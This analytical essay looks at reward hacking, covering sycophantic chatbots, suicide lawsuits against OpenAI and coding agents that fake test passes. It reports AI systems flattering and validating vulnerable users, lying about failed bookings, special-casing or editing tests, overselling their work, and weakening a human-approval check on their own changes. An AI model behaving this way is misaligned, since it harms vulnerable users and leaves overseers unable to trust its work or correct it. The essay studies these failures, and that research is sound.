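Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are a cheaper source of judgments, because users click them for free.

This kind of training can turn a slight preference into a near-constant habit. Suppose a user drafts a furious email to a colleague. If 60 percent of raters prefer a reply that calls the email justified, and 40 percent prefer one that suggests waiting a day, the flattering reply scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Developers usually add a penalty of strength β for moving too far from the original model. In theory, the optimal policy under this penalty multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by e^(0.405/β). With β at 0.1, a common setting in research, the odds rise about 58-fold. A model that started by giving each reply half the time would flatter the user about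 98 percent of the time after training.

Collecting more ratings would not fix this, because approval differs from people's interests in systematic ways. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several. People like replies that support what they already believe. They rate a reply immediately, but its effects may take months to appear. They also can't see everything the software did, so they may reward a false report of success. For someone in a crisis, the delay matters most, because a soothing reply can get a thumbs-up that night and still leave them worse off.

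### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memory, and included newer training data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

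A modest change in the weights given to reward signals can reverse what training favours. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal, but 0.5 points higher on user feedback. If the primary signal has 80 percent of the weight and user feedback has 20 percent, flattery loses by 0.06 points. At 60 and 40 percent, it wins by 0.08. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but a new signal could have made training favour flattery in this way even though the old one still penalised it.

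OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI went with the favourable results over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the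 wrong call".

The trial with users was unlikely to catch the fault because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These largely measure approval, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on them.

If OpenAI's explanation is right, the update passes the first three of the four questions. User approval was a specific score, reinforcement learning trained the model to raise it, and the resulting flattery went against the company's written principles for the model. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the flattery, which makes the case more like the circling boat than Uber's braking delay. But OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and it did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,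 said only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

No public evidence connects a death to the few days when the update was live.

### Learning whom to flatter

Williams and colleagues trained chatbots directly on user feedback to study how a good average rating can hide harm to a few users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the ratings, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

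In one setting, users talked about harmful urges, such as drug use or violence, and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged those urges. In another, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking software failed without their seeing it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging harmful urges and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

Most real people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first experiment with only 2 percent of the simulated users rating such replies highly. The background text described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable 2 percent and gave everyone else sensible advice. It did much the same when the background text didn't describe the vulnerable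 users as gullible.

Even such a small group can affect what training rewards. Suppose encouragement gains one point from vulnerable users, who make up 2 percent of the total, and loses one point with everyone else. A chatbot that encourages everyone loses an average of 0.96 points per conversation, so training will eliminate the habit. If the chatbot can tell the groups apart and encourages only vulnerable users, it gains an average of 0.02 points. So the more information a chatbot has about its users, the more easily training can produce selective harm. This makes memory features a concern. OpenAI reports that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

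Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. That often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The researchers think this would be harder to detect than a lie.

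Standard tests mostly failed to detect the damage. Even when every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as before on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2 percent of users rewarded such replies, the scores were no different from before. Adding safety data improved the scores without fixing the behaviour, so a developer might think the problem had gone away.

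The study used simulated users, and the researchers decided in advance that the vulnerable ones would reward harmful advice, so it doesn't show how many real people would. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, while some of the people who later died had exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT. The experiment is still good evidence that a model can learn in training to pick out a small group of vulnerable users if those users rate harmful advice highly.

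### Why people prefer the flattering version

Real people seem to reward sycophancy, at least in mild forms. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested 11 language models on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed what users had done about 50 percent more often than people did. In 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models on average found the writer not at fault 51 percent of the time.

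The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful or irresponsible actions, counting only replies that explicitly took a side. A typical model took a side on about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements. The human answers used for comparison came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, so they may be less flattering than what a user's own friends would say. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current chatbots.

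Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a franker one. After eight rounds of conversation, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right. They were also about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

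This is direct evidence that people can approve of advice that is against their interests, and it does not depend on anyone being mentally ill. A developer that trained on these ratings would reward the chatbot that gave worse advice. However, the study measured intentions and deliberately used fairly low-stakes disputes, so it is far from showing that such advice leads to suicide.

### Adam Raine and Mathias Habib

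Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents allege in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. When he wrote that life was meaningless, it allegedly answered that this "makes sense in its own dark way". According to the complaint, when he later wrote that he wanted someone in his family to find a sign of what he was planning and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden from them. His parents sued that August, and the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported their allegation that the chatbot also gave him information about methods.

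Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork and photo captions, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced bleak ideas he hadn't asked about. In late March he asked it whether he should kill himself. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT continued the conversation and romanticized death. His father told KQED in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the conversations had made Mathias believe a person of his character was bound to suffer.

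Other families make similar allegations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight lawsuits in the first request to coordinate the California cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Another case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that his estate alleges ChatGPT fed his delusions in the weeks before the deaths.

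Some deaths involve practical advice more than flattery. The parents of a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose allege that ChatGPT encouraged his drug use and failed to warn him about lethal combinations (Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*, 2026). Another family says ChatGPT designed a schedule for taking their daughter, who had epilepsy, off the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A chatbot might give such advice because agreeing to help earns approval, or because it is mistaken about the medical facts, which could happen even if its objective were perfect.

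The lawsuits usually make three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that ChatGPT validated despair or delusion, that OpenAI's pursuit of approval or engagement made it do so, and that the conversations caused the death.

### Did ChatGPT validate despair?

This claim is the easiest to check because the conversations exist in writing. The Raine complaint quotes many of the messages, and several go well beyond sympathy. In the quoted messages, ChatGPT told a suicidal teenager that feeling numb after a loss is common, as a counsellor might, but it also asked him to hide his plans from his family.

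In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI said the family had quoted selectively and that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Both OpenAI's account and the family's could be accurate. The complaint says he was sending more than 300 messages a day by April, so ChatGPT could have referred him to a helpline 100 times (in the United States, people can call or text 988) and also sent many replies that undermined those referrals. But a few terrible replies among thousands would be a different fault from constant validation, and the full transcripts are needed to tell which occurred.

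The public evidence in Mathias Habib's case is mostly allegations by his family and their lawyers. His father says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That is consistent with a chatbot that kept returning to the same theme, but talking about Greek ethics is not in itself harmful.

### Did training for approval cause it?

The April update cannot explain the deaths of Adam Raine, who died almost two weeks before OpenAI released it, or Mathias Habib, whose last conversations took place about a year after OpenAI withdrew it. Earlier versions of GPT-4o could have had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI says its reward signals depend partly on whether users like an answer, and nothing suggests that this began in April 2025. In lawsuits filed that November, seven plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was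 "dangerously sycophantic", according to Fortune (2025).

The same transcripts have at least three other possible explanations. One comes from the Raine complaint, which alleges that OpenAI changed the model's written rules. In 2022 ChatGPT was supposed to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, the complaint says, OpenAI instructed it to give users "a space" to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation", but still not to encourage self-harm. OpenAI allegedly loosened the rules again in February 2025. If ChatGPT kept Adam talking because of such an instruction, the fault was a decision people made, as with Uber's one-second delay.

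OpenAI has offered a different explanation. A spokesperson said ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025)). That would be a malfunction, like a car failing to recognise a truck, rather than reward hacking, unless training for approval also determined what the model did once the safeguards had weakened.

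Sycophancy in language models may instead come from the text they first learn to predict, in which people often agree with and comfort one another. Williams and colleagues note that researchers don't know how much of it comes from reinforcement learning and how much was there before.

The families' legal argument makes it harder to classify the deaths as reward hacking. The Raines say ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" and that OpenAI built it to create dependency. If so, OpenAI got the behaviour it wanted, and the deaths resulted from a bad purpose or a reckless trade-off instead of reward hacking. OpenAI has described an unintended side effect, which fits reward hacking better, but it was describing the April update, not the versions that Adam Raine used.

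The lawsuits also tend to treat approval and engagement as the same thing. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained on approval. It has not said that it trained ChatGPT to lengthen conversations, but it did look at usage patterns when it decided whether to release an update. If it repeatedly chose the versions that people used more, that would be a kind of tuning for engagement, even without an engagement score in training.

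OpenAI could test much of this by training two copies of a model, one with user approval among its rewards and one without, and giving both the same long conversation up to the point where ChatGPT's replies became dangerous. If only the copy trained on approval validated the user's despair, the families would have strong evidence for their account. If both did, the cause would be something other than training on approval.

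### Did the conversations cause the deaths?

OpenAI says Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and it attributes his death to misuse of the product. His earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule out the chatbot as a cause. Most people who have such thoughts do not kill themselves, and what happens in the final weeks can matter a great deal.

The exchange about hiding his plans matters especially for the causal test. If the complaint is accurate, Adam was asking for a way to let someone intervene, and a better reply might have led to a conversation with his parents that day. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the family's allegation that OpenAI could also have stopped conversations about self-harm with the technology it uses to block requests for copyrighted material. A better reply or a block could have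 saved him, but it is harder to show that either probably would have. Simply ending the conversation might have left him more alone.

In the Habib case, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. That makes the chatbot a more plausible cause. But people often hide suicidal thoughts from family and friends, so the lack of another known cause is weaker evidence than transcripts that show the chatbot's role.

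Suppose that ChatGPT validated despair in five cases that ended in suicide. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance that training for approval was responsible, and that if it was, there is a 50 percent chance in each case that the person would otherwise have lived. The chance that approval training caused a particular death is then 25 percent, and the chance that it caused at least one of the five is about 48 percent. More cases can't raise that above 50 percent, because the doubt about training applies to all of them. These odds are only illustrative, and different versions of ChatGPT may have been trained differently. But if the odds are roughly right, learning how OpenAI trained the model would resolve more of the uncertainty than learning about another death.

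### Base rates and people who benefit

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The company cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure.

The estimate does not mean that ChatGPT made any of these people suicidal. The World Health Organization counts more than 720,000 suicides a year, or about 9 for every 100,000 people. At that rate, about 70,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would have used it in their last week, and some would have talked to it about dying. A few dozen lawsuits therefore can't show whether ChatGPT increases or reduces suicides. A 1 percent increase would mean about 700 more deaths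 a year, too few to detect in national statistics.

Any deaths caused by the sycophantic update would also have been hard to detect. Among 500 million weekly users, roughly 500 would be expected to die by suicide in any four days. An additional 20 deaths would have been within ordinary variation, and no agency records whether a person who died had been using a chatbot. The absence of a documented death is therefore weak evidence that the update caused none.

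Only OpenAI could study these conversations at scale, and its capacity to read them seems limited. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the tiny team that reviews users' messages cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

Some people do better with a chatbot than with nothing. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave about half of 210 adults with mental health problems access to a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average, a much larger improvement than in the waiting-list group. But researchers had built Therabot for therapy and monitored its conversations, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, and about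 3 percent said it had halted their suicidal thinking. That study was closer to everyday use, but it relied on self-reports and had no comparison group.

Like the robotaxis, ChatGPT could therefore prevent more deaths than it causes and still have a fault that kills people. Good advice doesn't depend on flattery, so developers could remove the sycophancy and keep the help, if they can separate the two. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that some users would like the chatbot less after that change.

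### The lawsuits in December 2026

In February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge brought twelve of the cases together (*Order Re*, 2026). The lawyers who requested this alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to foster dependency, partly through "heightened sycophancy". By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families say, or a service, as OpenAI says. If it is a service, the stricter rules for defective products would not apply.

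Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court, and in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the case (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The ruling concerned the case's overlap with a separate one in state court, not whether ChatGPT caused the deaths. OpenAI is also asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

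On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and increase engagement, much as states had alleged against Meta. They also give examples of ChatGPT assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it. But a state could probably prove that OpenAI misled parents without proving that a chatbot's replies caused any deaths, or that a reward signal had shaped those replies.

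## Software agents that fake success

Developers usually need someone's opinion to judge a chatbot's reply, but they can check a computer program by running it. Coding agents are language models that write, run and edit software with little supervision, and their training often rewards them for passing automated tests, which is a proxy for producing working software. Some agents have learned to pass tests with software that doesn't work, or to report unfinished work as done. This form of reward hacking could kill people, but nobody has shown that it has, and the main studies of it document no deaths or injuries.

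### How an agent learns to fake a pass

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. Suppose a hospital wants software that calculates a child's dose from their weight, and one test checks that the dose for a 10-kilogram child is 150 milligrams. An agent that can't get the formula right could add a line that returns 150 whenever the weight is 10, which programmers call special-casing. The test would pass, but an 11-kilogram child would still get the wrong dose. The agent could also edit the test, switch it off, or report that every test passed when it hadn't run any.

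Training can reinforce special-casing even if the agent rarely tries it. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a problem that is too hard for it. The 99 honest attempts fail, and the one that uses special-casing passes. Only that attempt earns a reward, so reinforcement learning makes special-casing more likely.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested two language models on tasks that were impossible to pass honestly. After reinforcement learning that rewarded hacks, the models faked a pass on 52 and 13 percent of these tasks. After ordinary training on coding tasks that the researchers had not deliberately made hackable, they did so on 0.5 and 6.4 percent. Rewarding models for passing tests therefore doesn't have to teach them much cheating, but it can if the tests are easy to cheat.

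False reports of completion may have a similar cause. Tests cover only part of most jobs, so people or other models grade the rest, and they may not notice what is missing. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes agents that skipped the trickier parts of large tasks and then produced long lists of what they had done, sometimes with check marks. When asked whether they followed all the instructions, these agents typically admit at once that they did not. Greenblatt guesses that training rewarded agents for leaving out the parts where a failure would be obvious. This account comes mostly from using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually hard tasks. Greenblatt expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to see much less of this behavior.

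### Measuring how often agents cheat

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, caught OpenAI's o3 model cheating. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, its code copied the correct answer from the scoring program's memory and stopped the scorer from measuring the real running time. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one broad set of tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on another set, where it could see the entire scoring function.

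o3 did not seem to misunderstand what people wanted. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics chip followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it to behave made little difference either. On one task it planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs, and adding "Please do not cheat" left the figure at 80 percent, according to METR results that Rogero reprints. METR ran each version of the instructions only 20 times, so it could have missed a modest effect.

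Rogero also describes METR's Frontier Risk Report for February and March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, using elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric. METR's 2025 results show that the rate of cheating can vary widely between sets of tasks.

An ordinary test can't distinguish an honest pass from a faked one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making tests contradict the written specification. One kind of task changes a single expected answer, and another adds a test that contradicts an existing one. A program that follows the specification fails, so every pass counts as cheating. The researchers instructed agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test.

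When one test in a task required a wrong answer, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of tasks drawn from real software projects but only 2.9 percent of self-contained programming puzzles. Some agents edited the tests after being told not to. Others wrote code that treated the test inputs as special cases, or redefined equality so that any comparison succeeded. On puzzles with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92 percent to 1 percent. On the software projects, giving it a way to stop and ask for human help cut the rate from 54 to 9 percent.

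Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used a similar design to compare models' stated choices with their behavior. They wrote 20 small tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification, and gave them to five models under varying conditions. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of its attempts, although it had never chosen the shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas about work.

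"Cheating" may be too harsh a word for some of this. The instructions told agents to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed, without stating which took priority. Ozer and Nti later added a sentence that gave the specification priority, and no model cheated in 280 attempts.

An agent that doesn't tell the user about the conflict is harder to excuse. In the main experiment, only 27 percent of the cheating attempts ended with a report that clearly explained the conflict. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a temperature converter that gave the boiling point of water as 210°F instead of 212°F, because a faulty test required it. In its report, the model called this a "calibration expectation" and said that all five tests passed.

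The evidence on whether pressure makes agents cheat more is weaker. Ozer and Nti told some agents that they had failed repeatedly and threatened others with shutdown. Cheating rose slightly overall, but the increase was not statistically significant after the planned correction. In a later analysis of the three models that cheated, repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68 to 86 percent, while the shutdown threat had no effect. *Chasing the Public Score* studied users who kept asking for a higher score on a file whose correct answers the agent could read. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the answers within ten rounds.

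Clear instructions do not always work as well as they did in Ozer and Nti's small tasks. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to get existing software running and made up replacements for missing components. Telling them not to do this reduced the fabrication but did not end it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted.

### Why faked work can pass review

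Someone who reads the code may catch a special case. Zhong and colleagues found that AI reviewers caught 86 to 89 percent of cheating attempts on the self-contained puzzles, but only 42 to 65 percent on the larger software projects. In one missed case, an agent had to make a program stop using an outdated setting, but a faulty test required that setting to take precedence. The agent followed the test and said it was preserving "backward compatibility", and the reviewer accepted this explanation. A busy human might have accepted it too, because programmers often have good reasons to support old settings.

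Greenblatt reports that agents' descriptions of their work sometimes convinced AI reviewers that the agents had achieved something they had not. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews. Work that involved cheating could also look better than honest work because the agent overstated what it had achieved.

Asking an agent what it did can reveal cheating that it had not mentioned. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models puzzles from ImpossibleBench and recorded every action in a log they could not alter. The models cheated 55 times, always by special-casing. Ghosh then asked for a final report on what the agent had changed, why, and anything the user should know, and all 55 reports named the special case. Before that request, Claude Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 cheats. An AI reviewer that read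 only the final reports caught every cheat.

This is encouraging, but these were short puzzles, and Ozer and Nti's agents often left the conflict out of their reports. A final report also helps only if someone asks for it and reads it. If an agent finishes 50 jobs a day and a programmer checks only whether the tests passed, the programmer will use the code even when the report honestly explains what the agent did.

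### Cheating in real projects

Transluce's *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild* (2026) looked for similar behaviour in 8,600 real sessions. Most of the evidence comes from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of work by open-source developers outside Transluce. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against detailed written rules, and a second model argued against every verdict that a case was severe.

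About 1.9 percent of sessions contained severe "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakened a check on its own work without permission. About 1.8 percent contained severe "overselling", or misleading claims of success. In one session, a project required a human to approve any change to its main code. The agent removed that requirement, merged its own changes, and put the requirement back. The new code then went live automatically on a test system. In another session, a tool for asking the user questions returned 16 blank answers. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow.

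These rates are rough. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules, so the rate among everyone else was probably closer to 1 percent. The rates may also be too low, because many sessions had no review process to evade and transcripts often don't contain enough information to prove that a skipped test mattered. "Severe" also covers blatant behaviour with no serious consequences, such as the invented decisions, which the user noticed and the agent then reversed.

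It is also unclear how many of these cases are reward hacking. An ordinary work session has no score, so the link to training has to be inferred. Transluce attributes many of the severe evasion cases to overeager agents that decided a small change did not need the full process. An agent could learn this from training that rewarded finished tasks and ignored skipped checks, but the transcripts can't show whether it did.

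*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, is a larger collection, with 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, but it is much weaker evidence. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them. The model labelled only 217 of them (6.0 percent) as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. It rated 121 of all the reports (3.4 percent) as severe, meaning "irreversible or critical harm". The share of reward hacks that were severe may differ, because the full set includes other complaints, such as deleted files and unauthorized access. The totals also don't distinguish a lost database from an injured person. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about an agent that worked, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often agents fail.

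### Do more capable agents cheat more?

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite. They gave agents 30 large programming jobs, from a small file reader to an entire operating system. Agents could see tests of each feature but not a second set of tests that combined the same features. The researchers measured

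gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but more capable models passed more of the hidden ones, so they had smaller gaps between the two pass rates. The largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

One job was to build a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a computer. An agent first wrote a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it stored the expected outputs for the visible tests in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The software managing the run selected the table because it had the higher visible score.

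But deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked on their own but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, and Zhao and colleagues say the agent did not deliberately cheat. The gap between the two pass rates therefore measures poor programming as well as cheating, and unsurprisingly, better programmers have smaller gaps.

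ImpossibleBench removes that advantage because its tasks can't be passed honestly. It measures how often an agent cheats when it can't succeed, while SpecBench is closer to measuring how often users get bad work with good test results. These two rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose a weak agent can't honestly do 60 percent of its tasks and fakes half of those, so 30 percent of its work is fake. A stronger agent can't do 10 percent of its tasks and fakes 80 percent of those, so only 8 percent of its work is fake. If people then give the stronger agent harder tasks, until it can't do 60 percent of them either, and it still fakes 80 percent of those, 48 percent of its work will be fake.

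Differences between companies' training can also affect cheating more than differences in capability do. In Ghosh's experiment, the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7 percent of impossible tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for the larger Opus 5.5 and 1.7 percent for the smaller Haiku 5.5. The same Sonnet model never cheated in Ozer and Nti's study, which used different tasks and instructions. Either could explain the difference.

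Cheating can distort capability rankings. Rogero cites a report by the software company Cursor on 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. An AI auditor judged that 63 percent of the successes came from looking up a known solution. A model that is good at finding answers will look more capable on such a benchmark, so the link between capability and cheating could come partly from how people measure capability.

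The evidence doesn't support a general rule that stronger agents cheat more or less. A stronger agent has less need to cheat at a given job, but the cheats that remain may be harder to find. According to Rogero, METR reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. The next month, OpenAI agents broke into another company's servers while looking for test answers.

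### From a faked test to a death

Suppose an agent is writing software for an insulin pump that adjusts the dose using a glucose sensor. One test simulates a sensor that stops working, and the pump is supposed to stop too. The agent can't make this work, so it writes code that stops the pump only when it sees the exact readings used in the test. In use, a sensor fails in a slightly different way and the pump keeps delivering insulin. Similar faults could affect a car's automatic braking for pedestrians, or software that disconnects overloaded power lines. A fault in the power line software could cause a blackout, which can kill people who depend on electric medical equipment.

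Before any of these faults killed someone, several checks would have to fail.

| Check | Insulin pump | Car | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent has not seen | None covers this kind of sensor failure | None covers this kind of pedestrian | None covers this kind of overload |
| Code review | Reviewer misses or accepts the special case | Same | Same |
| Trials on equipment | Trials with a simulated patient miss the fault | Track and road trials miss it | Trials on a simulated grid miss it |
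| Approval | Regulator accepts the maker's test records | Maker or regulator certifies the car | Grid operator accepts the supplier's records |
| Separate safeguard | Dose limit or alarm doesn't prevent the overdose | Driver doesn't brake in time | Backup equipment and staff don't contain the outage |

Monitoring after release might not prevent the first death, but it could prevent later ones.

If each of the five checks missed one fake in ten, and the misses were independent, one fake in 100,000 would get past them all. But if the same agent writes the extra tests, explains the code to the reviewer and drafts the records for approval, those three checks could all miss the same fakes. In the worst case they would work as a single check, and one fake in 1,000 would get through. The trials and the separate safeguard are especially valuable because they don't rely on the agent's account of its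 work.

Volkswagen got diesel cars past regulators by programming them to recognise official emissions tests and use their full pollution controls only during those tests. This was deliberate fraud rather than reward hacking, but it shows that approval based on predictable tests can fail.

METR wrote in 2025 that the cheating it had seen would cause substantial harm only in "rather contrived" situations, because the agents cheated openly and their programs usually failed in obvious ways. That still seems true of most cases. Faults that appear only in rare conditions, like the pump's, are more worrying because the program would work normally until those conditions arose.

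A death may be more likely to come from software that gets fewer checks. A fault in a hospital's bed-management system or an ambulance service's address lookup can delay treatment, yet this software may not be regulated the way a pump is. Faked work could also enter a safety-critical product through an open-source component. Most of the sessions Transluce studied came from open-source projects. A manufacturer that uses an open-source component may not know that an agent wrote part of it or skipped a check.

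If someone died this way, the evidence could be better than for a death involving a social media feed or a chatbot. Programmers normally keep a history of every change, so an investigator could find the special case and perhaps the session that produced it. To meet the causal test, the investigator would also have to show that an honest agent would have left the software test failing, and that someone would then probably have fixed the fault before release. But an investigator who stopped at "software error" as the cause would never find out that an agent had faked the software test.

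## Counting the deaths and assigning responsibility

Nobody keeps a count of deaths caused by reward hacking, and an investigator who traced a death to a faked software test would have no official register in which to record that cause. None of the deaths described so far passes all four questions on the public evidence, but that reflects only what outsiders have been able to prove, so the true number could be zero or in the thousands.

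### What incident databases record

Airlines have to report accidents, and official investigators publish the causes. There has been no general requirement of this kind for AI, so researchers mostly work from news stories, as Pittaras and McGregor explain in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. A fatal robotaxi crash makes the news the same day, but the death of a patient whom software ranked too low for extra care probably never does.

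The AI Incident Database collects these stories. Pittaras and McGregor designed a set of labels for their technical causes, and experts applied it to 41 incidents, about 12 percent of the database at the time. The experts found nearly four technical causes per incident on average, but marked about half of their labels as only "potential". They spent 20 to 30 minutes on each incident, whereas the NTSB, even with Uber's logs, needed 20 months to explain Elaine Herzberg's death.

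The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, which describes these labels, lists "generalization failure" as the most common known cause, with 68 incidents. Reward hacking is not among the top five. Annotators can add new labels, but to label an incident as reward hacking they would have to know what the company trained its system to maximise, and journalists seldom find that out.

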